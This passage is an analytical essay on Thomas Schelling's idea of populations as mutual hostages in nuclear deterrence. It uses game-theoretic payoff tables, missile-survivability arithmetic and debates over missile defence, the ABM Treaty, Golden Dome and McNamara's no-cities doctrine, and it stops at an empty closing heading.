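The Soviet Union had reason to fear an American surprise attack, and the United States could offer only its word that it would not launch one. Schelling suggested making that promise believable by sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia. The children would attend American establishments built for the purpose, and each year's class would arrive before the previous one left. He was explicit that the children would be hostages and that the purpose was not cultural exchange. At the time, the plan would have meant sending about four million children a year.

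Retellings often change the proposal. Scarry's essay against nuclear deterrence, *The Extortionist's Doctrine* (2024), describes a swap in which Russian children would also spend their kindergarten year in the United States. Schelling proposed sending only American children, and he doubted that a reciprocal programme would work as well. Even if the fear of harming Russian children did keep the Soviet government from attacking, he thought it "nearly impossible" for that government to convince Americans of this. He still thought a promise from one side was better than none, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to strike first if it felt safe from attack.

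He had the same worry about traditional hostages. A king who sends his daughter to his enemy's court may still fail to reassure the enemy, who suspects that he dislikes her. The Irish Times' *Schelling Helped Stop the Cold War Turning Very Hot* (2005) suggests that the American children might have convinced Moscow because no president, "not even Nixon", would risk the wrath of so many parents. This reasoning holds whatever the president feels about children, but it depends on parents being able to punish him, which Soviet parents could hardly do to their own leaders.

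In many ways the kindergarten exchange is closer to medieval practice than to the balance of terror. Each government deliberately sends hostages to live on the other's soil, and each child goes home after a year. Schelling nevertheless presents the exchange and the balance of terror as equivalent. He wrote that the superpowers could trade their children "with enormous discomfort and breach of constitutional rights" or agree to leave them unprotected at home, and that either way each would have the same power over the other's children.

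The equivalence fails at one important point. An American attack on Russian cities would kill American children living there without any decision by Moscow. Children in Chicago would die only if the Soviet Union retaliated, which requires surviving weapons and a decision to use them. The kindergarten exchange therefore makes p in the deterrence condition close to 1 without relying on anyone's willingness to take revenge, an advantage lost when populations stay at home. Schelling's other suggestion, that both governments move to one island and occupy alternate blocks of the same city, has the same advantage.

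Schelling admits in a footnote that hostages are hard to define, because they can support a threat as well as a promise. The United States kept divisions in Europe to show that it couldn't stay out of a war there. If the soldiers weren't hostages, he says, their wives and children were, and may have been the more persuasive "trip wire". The families made America's threat to fight more believable, while the kindergarten would have done the same for its promise not to attack. He adds that invaders may have to avoid the peak tourist season so that they don't capture hostages nobody meant to give.

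### What a hostage is worth, and to whom

The king's unloved daughter is a poor hostage because he values her too little. The economist Oliver Williamson noticed that a hostage can also be a poor one because the recipient values it too much. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, uses an example from ordinary business. A manufacturer may have to build special equipment to supply one customer, and the equipment is nearly worthless if the customer cancels. Going to court is slow and uncertain, so the customer can reassure the manufacturer by putting up something he will lose if he backs out.

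Williamson gives this hostage two values. If the customer cancels, he loses *h* and the manufacturer receives α*h*, where α ranges from 0 to 1. The manufacturer receives everything the customer loses if α is 1 and nothing if α is 0.

Suppose the customer could save 30 by cancelling. A hostage worth 50 to him is enough to stop him, whatever α is. Suppose also that the manufacturer expects to earn 20 from completing the order. If the hostage is worth 50 to the manufacturer too, he would do better to provoke a cancellation and keep it. If it is worth only 5 to him, he has no reason to do so. Williamson therefore advises a king who is known to love two daughters equally to send the ugly one as the hostage. She restrains her father just as well, and the other king has less reason to find an excuse for keeping her.

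Enemy populations at first seem to meet this test very well. A government that cares about its citizens at all values them enormously, so *h* is large. Dead citizens are worth nothing to the enemy who killed them, so α is close to zero. Neither superpower therefore had a motive to invent a breach by the other as a pretext for killing its citizens.

But a low α, meaning that the hostage is worth little to its holder, also weakens the threat. When a business customer cancels, the manufacturer is happy to take the money. A government whose enemy has just attacked gains nothing useful by killing the enemy's civilians, so it has no material reason to retaliate, just as it had no temptation to cheat. This may also partly explain why medieval hostages were rarely executed.

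Williamson distinguishes credible commitments, which parties make to each other to protect a relationship, from credible threats, which one party makes alone to gain an advantage over a rival. The superpowers' weapons had features of both. Each government built them on its own, against a rival, and would have preferred to be the only one that had them. But the two arsenals together worked like a reciprocal commitment, even though neither side had meant to make one.

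### Hostages who live at home

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, has another reason to hesitate over the word "hostage". In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he observes that nuclear weapons let governments threaten people without holding them captive. The people of Moscow and Detroit went to work and took holidays, and most of them probably went weeks without thinking about the missiles.

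Whether the lack of confinement counts against Schelling depends on why he calls these people hostages. He was explaining the incentives of the leader being threatened. Confinement matters a great deal to the hostage but less to that leader, who would lose the same people whether they died in a cell or at home. For Schelling's purpose, a person whom the enemy can kill at any time is hostage enough. In the older arrangement, captivity was mostly a way to ensure that the holder could carry out his threat.

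Walzer's observation shows that citizens who live normally are easier to forget than captives, a difference the comparison hides. A captive's absence reminds his family every day of what they could lose, while a leader has to imagine the loss of citizens. Citizens also take part in the arrangement in a way no medieval hostage did. An American taxpayer was a hostage to Moscow while helping to pay for the missiles that held Russians hostage.

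### Mutual security and the prisoner's dilemma

Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, reads Schelling as a defender of mutual security, though his critics often remember him as a theorist of threats. In her account, he began by assuming that both superpowers wanted peace and had no wish to dominate. He favoured a retaliatory force just good enough to survive an attack and answer it, with each side offering "peace for peace and war for war". Strategists who opposed this position wanted the United States to be able to fight and win at every level, including a long nuclear war. Amadae calls their approach NUTS, for nuclear utilization targeting selection, and traces how it became official policy under President Carter in 1980.

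Amadae thinks Schelling helped his opponents by using the wrong game. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In an *assurance game*, each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, and the only obstacle is fear that the other won't. Amadae says Schelling settled on the prisoner's dilemma because the stakes were so high and neither side could be sure what the other intended. She argues that strategists who accepted that model also accepted that each side would most like to attack an enemy who holds back, and that this led to the pursuit of superiority.

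To illustrate how hostages change the game, suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attack is worth 20 if nobody retaliates, and that losing one's cities subtracts 100. If both sides attack at once, each slightly weakens the other's attack. If the victim has a 90 percent chance of retaliating, attacking a side that holds back has an expected value of 20 − (0.9 × 100) = −70.

| One side's choice | If the other holds back | If the other attacks |
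|---|---|---|
| No retaliation possible: hold back | 0 | −100 |
| No retaliation possible: attack | 20 | −80 |
| Retaliation 90% likely: hold back | 0 | −100 |
| Retaliation 90% likely: attack | −70 | −95 |

Without retaliation, attacking is better whatever the other side does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With retaliation, holding back is better if the other side holds back, and attacking is slightly better if the other side attacks, which makes it an assurance game. The hostages change what each government prefers without making the two trust each other. Amadae herself says that by the late 1960s both countries had forces able to withstand a first strike, and that the arms agreement that followed eliminated any remaining prisoner's dilemma.

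Amadae's stronger objection is that the retaliation might not come. A government that only weighs consequences has no reason to destroy the enemy's cities once deterrence has failed. If the enemy sees this, the 90 percent falls toward zero and the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Her example is Carter, who she writes was so scrupulous that nobody could believe he would preside over massive retaliation. Strategists concluded that only a plan to fight on toward victory would give a president a reason to retaliate.

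Amadae goes too far in holding that Schelling's defence *necessarily* failed for this reason. With these numbers, attacking a side that holds back stops being worthwhile once retaliation is slightly more than 20 percent likely. Few governments would risk their cities on an 80 percent chance that the victim will reason calmly about consequences an hour after losing its own. Schelling's idea of commitment also lets a leader hand the decision, before a crisis, to an agent whose resolve nobody doubts, so that the leader doesn't need a reason to retaliate afterwards. But an agent who is quick to retaliate may also act on a false alarm, and if the other side fears that, q rises along with p.

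## Protecting the missiles and leaving the people exposed

If hostages keep the peace, each side should protect its missiles, leave its people exposed, and hope that the enemy does the same. Schelling accepted this conclusion, which many readers have found perverse. He argued that weapons make war less likely if they can only kill people, and more likely if they can destroy other weapons.

### Scorpions and gunfighters

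In the 1950s people often compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle, an image from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Either scorpion can kill the other, but only by risking its own life. The image suited the belief that neither side would dare to use the bomb, a belief Wohlstetter had attacked.

Schelling preferred the example of two gunfighters. They are evenly matched, but whoever shoots first will probably live, so even a man who doesn't want a fight has a reason to shoot. Afterwards he can say that the other man "was about to kill me in self-defense", and that he fired in self-defence too. But if each man knows he would live long enough to shoot back with a steady hand, shooting first no longer saves the man who does it, and neither has much reason to fear that the other will try. The balance is then stable, even though the men are as evenly matched as before.

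Schelling judged nuclear weapons by whether they favored striking first. A missile that is too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, but too well hidden for the enemy to destroy, is as useful after an enemy attack as before it, so its owner can wait. A bomber on an open runway may not survive long enough to retaliate, and a missile designed to destroy enemy missiles is of little use once they have been launched. Weapons of these last two kinds are most useful to the side that starts the war, and Schelling called them "a tacit declaration to the enemy that one expects to strike first."

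In the deterrence condition, the hidden missile raises the enemy's p, the chance that he loses his cities if he attacks. It has little effect on q, the chance that he loses them if he holds back, because it can't help its owner disarm him. A missile that can destroy missiles weakens deterrence by lowering p for its owner, who may now escape retaliation, and raising q for the enemy, who has more reason to expect an attack.

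In his 1960 article Schelling admitted that this was an "anomaly" that challenged the tradition of disarmament. He applied the same reasoning even when it went against his own country's apparent advantage. The US Navy was urgently looking for better ways to find enemy submarines. He agreed that it had to, partly to learn how to hide its own, but he hoped the search would fail. He even doubted that Americans should want to be the only ones with undetectable submarines, because a Soviet government that knew its missiles were safe would have one less reason to fire them early.

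The test also counts against some kinds of openness. Schelling recalls that hurricane winds once immobilised a very large share of the B-36 bombers, which then made up most of the American retaliatory force. It was better for the Soviet Union to know only that such things could happen. Soviet inspectors at the bases would have known exactly when it happened, and that their country had a few days to act.

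Most weapons fall between the extremes. They can be used in a first strike but don't have to be, and Schelling conceded that a ban on everything with any effect against the enemy's weapons might leave too little to retaliate with. Judgments about particular systems also go out of date quickly, since a satellite that now warns of an attack may help an attacker choose targets a year later.

### The missile arithmetic

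Schelling's best-known illustration assumes that the defender needs 100 missiles left after an attack to punish the attacker adequately, and that each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at.

If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker can fire one at each and expect to leave 100, which is the safe level, so he needs just over 200 to push the number below it. If the defender has 400, one attacking missile per target leaves 200 and a second leaves 100, for a total of 800. If the defender has 800, the attacker needs three per target, or 2,400. Each time the defender doubles his force, the attacker needs one more missile per target.

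| Defender's missiles | Attacking missiles per target | Attacker needs more than | Survivors if the attacker has only as many as the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | 200 |
| 800 | 3 | 2,400 | 400 |

In general, against N missiles the attacker needs more than N × log₂(N ÷ 100).

The number of surviving missiles matters because it determines p. In the earlier case, where the gain from attacking is 20, the loss from retaliation is 100 and q is 0.1, the threat deters as long as p is above 0.3. Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 0.9 when at least 100 missiles survive and 0.25 when fewer do. (In reality p would fall gradually.) If each side has 200 missiles, an attacker who secretly builds a few more can reduce the extra expected loss from 80 to 15, which makes attacking worthwhile. With 800 on each side, he would have to secretly build another 1,600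 to do the same.

Schelling concluded that a limit on missiles might make both sides safer if the limit were high, because neither would need to panic about falling slightly behind and cheating would take an enormous effort. So an arms race does not always make war more likely. He said the example was much too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races over disarmament, and he was right to be cautious, because the result is sensitive to his assumptions.

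Schelling's calculation assumes, as he says in a footnote, that the attacker fires everything at once or can't see which targets he has already destroyed. If the attacker can see, he doesn't fire at destroyed targets again, and he needs two missiles on average for each one he destroys. He then needs about 600 missiles against 400, and 1,400 against 800, and he never needs more than twice as many as the defender has, however large the defender's force grows. But he has to pause between salvos to see what he has hit, and the defender may launch the surviving missiles during the pause.

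The other assumption is that each missile carries one warhead. The economist Martin McGuire examined the alternative in *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense* (1967). With single warheads, an attacker uses up more missiles than he destroys, so if war had to come, each side would prefer the other to start it by attacking missiles. If one missile can destroy two or more, each side would prefer to attack first, and McGuire saw "the potential for disastrous instability".

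In Schelling's example, every missile now carries four warheads, each with the same 50 percent chance of destroying its target. The attacker then needs only a little over 50 missiles against 200, and 600 against 800. The defender's surviving missiles also carry more warheads, so perhaps 25 of them would punish the attacker as severely as 100 did before. To reduce a force of 200 to 25, the attacker would need only about 150 missiles, so equal numbers no longer protect either side. Against 800 he would need about 1,000, so equal numbers still protect both sides, but by a much thinner margin than when he needed 2,400.

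### Why a shield can look like a threat

Schelling judged defences by what they protected. Suppose a defence forces the enemy to triple the size of his attack. Around Chicago, this may achieve little, because the enemy can build a larger force and still destroy the city. Around the retaliatory force, it may achieve a great deal, because a larger attack is harder to sneak past the warning system and more likely to leave some of that force intact. Defending missiles therefore raises the enemy's p and strengthens the bargain, while defending cities weakens it by taking back the hostages.

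A city defence too weak to save a country from a full attack can still do harm, because it may protect that country if it strikes first. Suppose two countries have 200 single-warhead missiles each, and one of them builds a defence that can stop 100 warheads. If the other country fires all its missiles at the defended cities, 100 warheads get through, so the defence hasn't saved them. But if the country with the defence strikes first, it can expect to leave its enemy with 100 missiles, and its defence can stop all of those.

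A government that builds a defence for its people may want only to save lives, but its enemy can't be sure of that, and has a new reason to build more missiles or to fire the ones it has before losing them. McGuire found the same danger when he combined missile defence with accurate multiple-warhead missiles. Striking first brought a larger relative advantage, and war did less damage to both sides, so the prospect of war deterred them less.

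McGuire did not oppose defence, however. He expected cheaper defences to rule out mainly the most destructive wars, and larger military budgets to rule out mainly the least destructive ones. A person can reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of war if that war would kill far fewer people, but the hostage argument provides no way to weigh the added risk against the lives saved.

Shelters reduce L, the size of the loss. With a gain of 20, and with p at 0.9 and q at 0.1, the threat stops deterring only when shelters have cut the loss from 100 to 25. A programme that saved a tenth of the population would therefore save many lives but hardly affect an attacker's decision. Timing is a worse problem because, as Schelling notes, people can evacuate or go underground only temporarily. A government that empties its cities in a crisis withdraws its hostages for a few days, and its enemy may wonder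 whether it plans to attack before they return.

A shelter might still be worth having against an accidental launch or a third country's missile, dangers that the hostage argument leaves aside.

### Putting exposure into law

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build significant defences against each other's long-range missiles. Each could have a small number of interceptors to guard its capital or a field of missiles. Keith Payne, a strategist and former Pentagon official, opposes the thinking behind the treaty. In *Deterrence Via Mutual Vulnerability?* (2022), he writes that American officials had begun to describe the exposure of their own cities as useful, having previously called it only unavoidable. The United States cancelled Safeguard, the missile defence it was then deploying.

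A treaty banning missile defences makes sense even if no defence could protect Chicago from a full attack. A weak defence might still stop the missiles an enemy had left after being struck first, and fear of that was enough to make each side build more missiles. The treaty is a way to prevent that fear and the expense of responding to it.

### Iklé's attack and Panofsky's reply

Fred Iklé attacked the whole arrangement in an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1973. He was then head of RAND's social science department (Nacht, *Nuclear Deterrence to the End of the Century*, 1983), and he later ran the government's arms control agency. Michael Krepon reproduces the essay's main passages in *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

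Two of Iklé's objections were practical. Churchill had admitted in 1955 that the deterrent didn't cover lunatics, or a dictator in the mood of Hitler in his last bunker, and Iklé complained that strategists were ignoring this gap. He also objected that no one could rule out a fatal accident or unauthorised launch.

His third objection was moral and used Schelling's own comparison. He wrote that preventing war in this way rested on something people had condemned since the Dark Ages, "the mass killing of hostages." He thought the language of strategy hid this from the people who used it. The term "assured destruction" leaves out what is to be destroyed, and he suggested that "assured genocide" would make the truth too plain.

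Schelling had used the word "hostage" to explain why the standoff might hold, while Iklé used it to describe what would happen if the standoff failed. A defender of deterrence can answer that it aims to prevent killing, but the difficulty remains because the threat works only if a great many people stand ready to carry it out.

Iklé proposed building missile defences, replacing genocidal weapons with precise ones, and ending plans for prompt retaliation. He objected to haste because it left no time to check for mistakes, and Schelling held a similar view. A government whose missiles can survive an attack doesn't need to fire them within minutes of a warning.

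The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky replied in the same journal that October, in an article called *The Mutual Hostage Relationship Between America and Russia*. He argued that neither government could end mutual exposure by changing its policy, because the weapons existed and no defence could keep enough of them out. Even if an American president had renounced assured destruction, Soviet missiles could still have destroyed Chicago the same day. Henry Shue's *Conflicting Conceptions of Deterrence* (1985) cites the political scientist Robert Jervis for a later version of the same argument, which Shue found persuasive.

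So far, events have supported Panofsky's side of the dispute about defence. In 1967 McGuire expected effective missile defences at a bearable cost in the 1970s. In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was supposed to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete," but Shue observed two years later that it still depended on technological breakthroughs that had not yet happened. Even Payne, writing in 2022, grants that protecting American cities against a large attack may not be feasible.

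But the reply doesn't meet Iklé's moral objection. Americans may have no choice about their own exposure, but they can choose what to threaten in return. Chicago's vulnerability doesn't mean anyone must plan to burn Leningrad. Shue thought hardly any Soviet civilians bore enough responsibility for their government's policies to be justly at risk of death.

### Payne's case against accepting exposure

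The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 so that it could deploy a modest defence against states such as North Korea. It continued to accept that Russia could destroy its cities. By 2022 some American scholars wanted Washington to acknowledge that China could do so too, and Payne argued against them.

He starts by arguing that a country can be partly exposed and partly protected. American missiles already sit in hardened silos and submarines, so even believers in mutual exposure want to defend something. Defences can also be good enough against a small attack but not a large one.

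He worries about small attacks. In his account, Russia and China hope to seize territory in their own regions and keep the United States out by threatening a limited nuclear strike. They expect Washington to give way because it cares more about its cities than about the territory. A defence that could stop a few missiles would weaken this threat, because the attacker would have to send many more to be sure of hitting anything, and an attack of that size would probably bring devastating retaliation.

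The usual objection is that Russia and China would just build more missiles. Payne answers that this would restore their ability to launch a large attack, which retaliation already deters, but would not make the threat of a small one credible again.

This argument is serious and compatible with most of what Schelling wrote, since the hostage bargain was never supposed to stop limited threats. Payne's evidence about Russian and Chinese intentions is weaker. It consists largely of public threats, from which he infers a common strategy that neither government has confirmed. He has also long favoured missile defence, and Shue's notes list him among the advocates of Reagan's programme in 1984.

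Payne is too quick to dismiss the objection about building more missiles. Interceptors would work just as well against a few missiles that had survived an American first strike as against a few fired to frighten Washington. A Russian or Chinese planner who fears a first strike therefore has reason to care about even a thin defence, and China has more reason than Russia because its arsenal is smaller. Payne sees the defence as a way of resisting blackmail, but the planner may see it as a fall in America's p, which he can raise again by building more missiles.

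### Golden Dome and the end of New START

The dispute is now about an actual programme, known as Golden Dome. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a defence against all forms of missile attack, including attacks by "peer" adversaries. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that fully carrying out the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has said his version will cost $185 billion over ten years. The Pentagon refused to brief the budget office, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the gap comes from building a smaller system.

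Guetlein gave a partial answer in September 2026. The first stage, due by 2028, will combine existing systems to defend against attacks by rogue states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the leaders who would order retaliation. The second, due by 2035, depends on new technology such as directed energy. The Space Force is also running a prize competition for space-based interceptors, with flight tests due to begin in 2027.

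The first stage is fairly benign by Schelling's test. As Wohlstetter had pointed out, somebody has to survive to give the order to retaliate, so defending the leaders against a decapitation strike makes retaliation more certain, much as defending the missiles does. But a large constellation of interceptors in orbit could threaten the ability to retaliate that Russia and China rely on, and their governments have to plan for the 2030s before they know which system the United States will have.

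Golden Dome may not get the money. In November its deputy director said that work was continuing on funds from fiscal 2026 (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). The same week, Senate appropriators published a draft bill that slashed the president's new $17 billion request (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026).

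The limits on offensive weapons have also ended. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. In that week's episode of their podcast, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's central limits. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, reports in his editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there are still no negotiations with either Russia or China.

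On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. They gave no timetable (Reuters in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026) and announced no arms control talks. Putin said their declaration set no ambitious goals.

That morning Trump had told Fox News, "You only need about ten, if you really want to know the truth," according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Richard Rovere had said much the same in the 1950s. Wohlstetter replied that the ten weapons might never reach their targets, and that answer still applies.

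Kimball wants the nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. Schelling's arithmetic supports the promise much more strongly than the freeze. If both sides add equal numbers of single-warhead missiles, each also has more targets to destroy, so a first strike becomes no more attractive. Extra warheads on existing missiles let each side destroy more targets, while the number of targets stays the same. Missiles on hidden submarines would still survive, which limits the gain from striking first, but missiles in silos would become more tempting to attack and riskier to hold back.

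## Sparing cities during a nuclear war

Schelling thought deterrence could still prevent worse destruction after a nuclear war had begun. Suppose each side has attacked the other's missile sites, but most people in both countries are still alive. Each government can still protect its own people by threatening the other's. Hostages are useful only while they are alive, so a government that wants to influence its enemy has a reason to spare the enemy's cities even during the war.

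Under the deterrence condition, a government that destroys enemy cities early weakens its own deterrent, because it has fewer cities left to threaten. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy leader would gain 20 by firing at American cities, and that he has ten cities of his own, each worth 10 to him. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.1, the threat to all ten adds 80 to his expected loss from firing. After seven are destroyed, the threat to the remaining three adds 24, which is still enough to deter him. After eight are destroyed, it adds 16, which is less than his gain, so he fires.

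### McNamara at Ann Arbor

Schelling writes that until 1962 people assumed an all-out war would end when both sides had used up their weapons. McNamara wanted other ways to end it. In February 1962 he told the American Bar Association that the United States might end a war on favourable terms by using its forces "as a bargaining weapon", according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966). He put a similar view to NATO ministers in Athens in May and made it public in June in a commencement address at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor.

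The address, which survives with some cuts as *The No-Cities Doctrine* (McNamara, 1962), is mostly about NATO. McNamara said that no enemy could rationally start a nuclear war, but that governments often act on misunderstandings, so the alliance had to plan for one. In such a war, the United States would aim at the enemy's forces. Even after a massive surprise attack, it would still have enough weapons in reserve to destroy the enemy's society, which would give the enemy "the strongest imaginable incentive" to spare American cities. McNamara thought missile submarines were especially suitable for the reserve because they were hard to attack.

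People called the policy of sparing cities the "no-cities strategy". Schelling thought "cities strategy" was as good a name, because the policy at last took account of what cities were worth. If the United States could still destroy Soviet cities twelve or forty-eight hours later, and waiting did not decisively affect what Soviet forces could do in the meantime, destroying the cities at once would throw away its main means of bringing Moscow to terms.

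### A Spartan precedent

Schelling traced the idea to King Archidamus of Sparta, some 2,400 years earlier. In Thucydides' history, Archidamus advises the Spartans to prepare for war with Athens but to leave Athenian land alone for as long as they can. He tells them to think of the land "as though it was a hostage", which is more valuable the better it is looked after. He warns that driving the Athenians to desperation will make them much harder to deal with.

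The precedent is less encouraging than Schelling makes it sound. When Sparta sent Athens an ultimatum, the Athenian leader Pericles told his people that he would urge them to destroy their own property if he thought he could persuade them, to show that they wouldn't give in to save it. After the Spartans invaded in 431 BC, the Athenians moved behind their walls, let the invaders ravage the farms, and fought on. A government can't abandon a city full of people as easily as the Athenians abandoned their fields, so cities should be more effective hostages than farmland. But a government can still try Pericles' defence by convincing the enemy that it is ready to bear the loss.

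### Two reasons for leaving cities alone

Schelling complained that people read McNamara's proposal as if attacking missiles and sparing cities were one policy. They treated it like an instruction at a shooting gallery with clay pipes and sitting ducks, where telling someone to shoot the pipes is the same as telling him not to shoot the ducks. Schelling thought attacking missiles and sparing cities each needed its own justification.

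| | Attacking weapons | Sparing cities |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on enemy missiles | Destroys them before launch | Gives the enemy a reason not to launch them |
| Kind of force | Brute force | Coercion |
| Main requirement | Enough weapons, and knowledge of where the enemy's are | An enemy who can see what is happening and control his own forces |
| Value to the weaker side | Small | Large |

Attacking missile sites and threatening cities can support each other. The attacks show the enemy that the war is serious, and any civilians they kill may make the threat to cities more believable. Schelling thought this might be better than attacking a few towns in cold blood as a demonstration.

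They can also conflict. A large attack on missiles may disrupt the enemy's command, leave him unsure whether his cities are targets, and make him hurry to use the missiles he has left. If he was going to fire them all anyway, the attacker should destroy as many as possible. If he would prefer to pause and negotiate, but would fire his missiles rather than lose them, the attack provokes the launch it was meant to prevent. The attacker wouldn't know which kind of enemy he faced, and Schelling thought a wrong guess either way would be dangerous.

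Some of his contemporaries drew the same distinction. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, said in December 1962 that it was wrong to equate sparing cities with a disarming first strike. The RAND economist Malcolm Hoag listed limiting damage in war and deterrence in war as separate objectives in a conference talk the following year (summarised in Weiler 1963).

The distinction between attacking weapons and sparing cities mattered more as Soviet forces became harder to destroy. By the mid-1960s the Defense Department was hinting that the United States couldn't count indefinitely on being able to disarm the Soviet Union. This weakened the case for attacking weapons but strengthened the case for sparing cities, because a country that can't destroy its enemy's missiles has to persuade the enemy not to fire them.

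Both policies are harder to follow if missiles are next to cities. The United States put most of its Minuteman missiles in thinly populated areas, although many of its bomber bases remained near towns. Some people suggested that the Soviet Union might put its missiles near cities to use its own population as a shield. Schelling thought this was a bad idea even for the Soviets. It might discourage an American attack on their missiles, but it wouldn't make destroying cities any more sensible.

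### When two parents hold each other's children

After the attacks on weapons are over, each side may still be able to destroy the other's cities. Schelling compared this situation to two parents kidnapping each other's children. Each wants to keep his own children safe and perhaps to settle some other disputes as well. Optimists instead expected the side with more weapons left to get its way, much as a driver with his whole family in the car might be expected to give way to one who has only part of his family with him.

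Holding each other's children helps keep the children safe, since each parent has a reason not to hurt those he holds, but it doesn't settle the parents' other disputes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the parents are quarrelling over land worth 10, and each threatens to kill a child unless the other gives up the land. Losing a child counts as a loss of 100. If only one parent gives way, the other gets the land, and if both do, they divide it. If both refuse, both carry out their threats. Each cell gives the first parent's result and then the second's.

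| | Second parent gives way | Second parent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First parent gives way** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| **First parent refuses** | 10, 0 | −100, −100 |

Each parent does best to refuse if the other will give way, and to give way if the other will refuse. There are therefore two stable outcomes, with a different winner in each. The numbers favour neither, so which one occurs depends on what each parent expects the other to do. A parent gains by refusing only if they think the chance that the other will refuse too is less than 1 in 21.

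Now suppose the first parent would lose two children, a loss of 200. He has to be surer that the second parent will give way before he refuses, since the chance that she won't must now be below 1 in 41. If he is that sure, he still refuses. If she expects him to refuse, she still does better to give way, although she has less to lose. Schelling makes the same point about cities. A side that can destroy two-thirds of its enemy while losing a third of its own country may still not get its way, and there is no reason to expect it to get two-thirds of whatever is in dispute.

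A parent might win by convincing the other parent that he is too stubborn to yield. Both know this, so each will suspect the other of pretending, and one may hurt a child to prove that he is serious. Some commentators predicted that if the Soviets destroyed one American city, the Americans would have to destroy two in return, the Soviets three, and so on until nothing was left. Schelling accepted that this could happen but didn't think it was the natural outcome. A country that destroys half as much in return isn't necessarily submitting, and like Pericles, it may show as much resolve by bearing a loss as by inflicting one.

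Schelling found a deliberate campaign against cities repellent. He said it had "the ugliness of torture", while he compared a single all-out attack to euthanasia. He suspected that people found the all-out attack easier to contemplate because it would leave nobody with anything to decide afterward. He still thought the campaign more responsible, and it would at least leave some people alive to save.

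### What restraint would require

A blockade does its harm slowly whether or not the blockading country wants it to, but governments fighting with nuclear weapons would have to slow the destruction deliberately. If both fired as fast as they could, each hoping the other would quit, everything might be destroyed before anyone could negotiate.

Schelling considered a threat in which the attacker can't ration the destruction of cities. A bomber fleet is approaching the enemy's cities. It can't stay in the air for long, and it can't turn back because the enemy would destroy it on the ground. The enemy may well believe the threat. But if he doesn't surrender in time, the attacker has to either destroy all the cities or call off the attack, and loses his influence over the enemy in both cases.

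**Working communications.** A missile takes about half an hour to arrive. If each side can see only where missiles land, one side may take more than 20 minutes to notice that the other has stopped firing. If it then stops too, the other may need another 20 minutes or more to notice, so a ceasefire that both governments want could take most of an hour to establish. Equipment that detects launches would shorten the delay. Bombers are harder to halt because they burn fuel while they wait, and if they go home, they may be easy targets or have no bases left to land at. Schelling assumed that the two governments would have been talking intensely before the war, so the task would be to keep the lines open.

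Killing the enemy's leaders might disorganise its attack, but it might also leave nobody able to order its forces to stop. Schelling couldn't say which effect would matter more without technical knowledge of how the enemy controlled its weapons. He found it just as hard to judge whether to spare the generals but not the politicians, since generals might be more willing to make a futile sacrifice or quicker to see that it was futile.

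**Control over one's own forces.** Suppose several nuclear weapons explode in the United States an hour after a ceasefire. The Soviet government may have resumed the war or taken a last revenge. But a submarine may also have missed the order, or a Soviet ally may never have joined the ceasefire. The American government would have only minutes to decide.

America's allies posed a similar problem. McNamara wanted central control of the war and argued that using a small national force against a great power's cities would be "tantamount to suicide". Schelling agreed that vulnerable allied weapons aimed at cities could ruin any attempt at restraint. But he pointed out that Britain or France might do well to hold back any weapons that could survive. As the superpowers used up their weapons, a small force would become relatively more important, and its owner might still be a nuclear power when the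 war ended.

### Bringing the war to an end

A war of this kind wouldn't stop by itself, because both sides would still have weapons and cities. Schelling thought how it ended could matter more than how it began. He thought a simple ceasefire was the most likely ending, since frightened governments with little time could agree on little else. They would then have to decide what to do with the remaining weapons. A side that had agreed to disarm might land its bombers at designated airfields, surface its submarines, and fire its missiles, preferably without warheads, at a place where the other side could watch them fall.

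During the bargaining, a government might get better terms by falsely hinting at hidden missiles, then suffer for it when it had to prove that it had none. Schelling also thought that an armistice might require hostages of the older kind, pledges like those of Caesar's time, because a victor's power to punish might fade long before the defeated side had finished keeping its promises. He suggested occupied communication centres, explosive charges placed in advance, or people.

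The governments might also have to agree on who would rule the defeated country, what would happen in regional wars, how to disarm in the long term, and what would become of alliances and borders. Schelling suggested thinking about these subjects beforehand because he expected the talks to be disorderly and incomplete. He thought the best time to start the talks would be during the crisis before a war.

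These requirements support the critics who called McNamara's proposal impractical. Schelling admitted that a war of this kind between two great powers was "beyond any experience from which we can draw easy lessons". He argued for trying restraint anyway, because a government that has kept its options open loses little if restraint fails, and one that has planned only to fire everything can't try it. This argument is convincing once a war has started, but most of the other objections concerned the effects of planning for restraint before a war.

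### Objections to the doctrine

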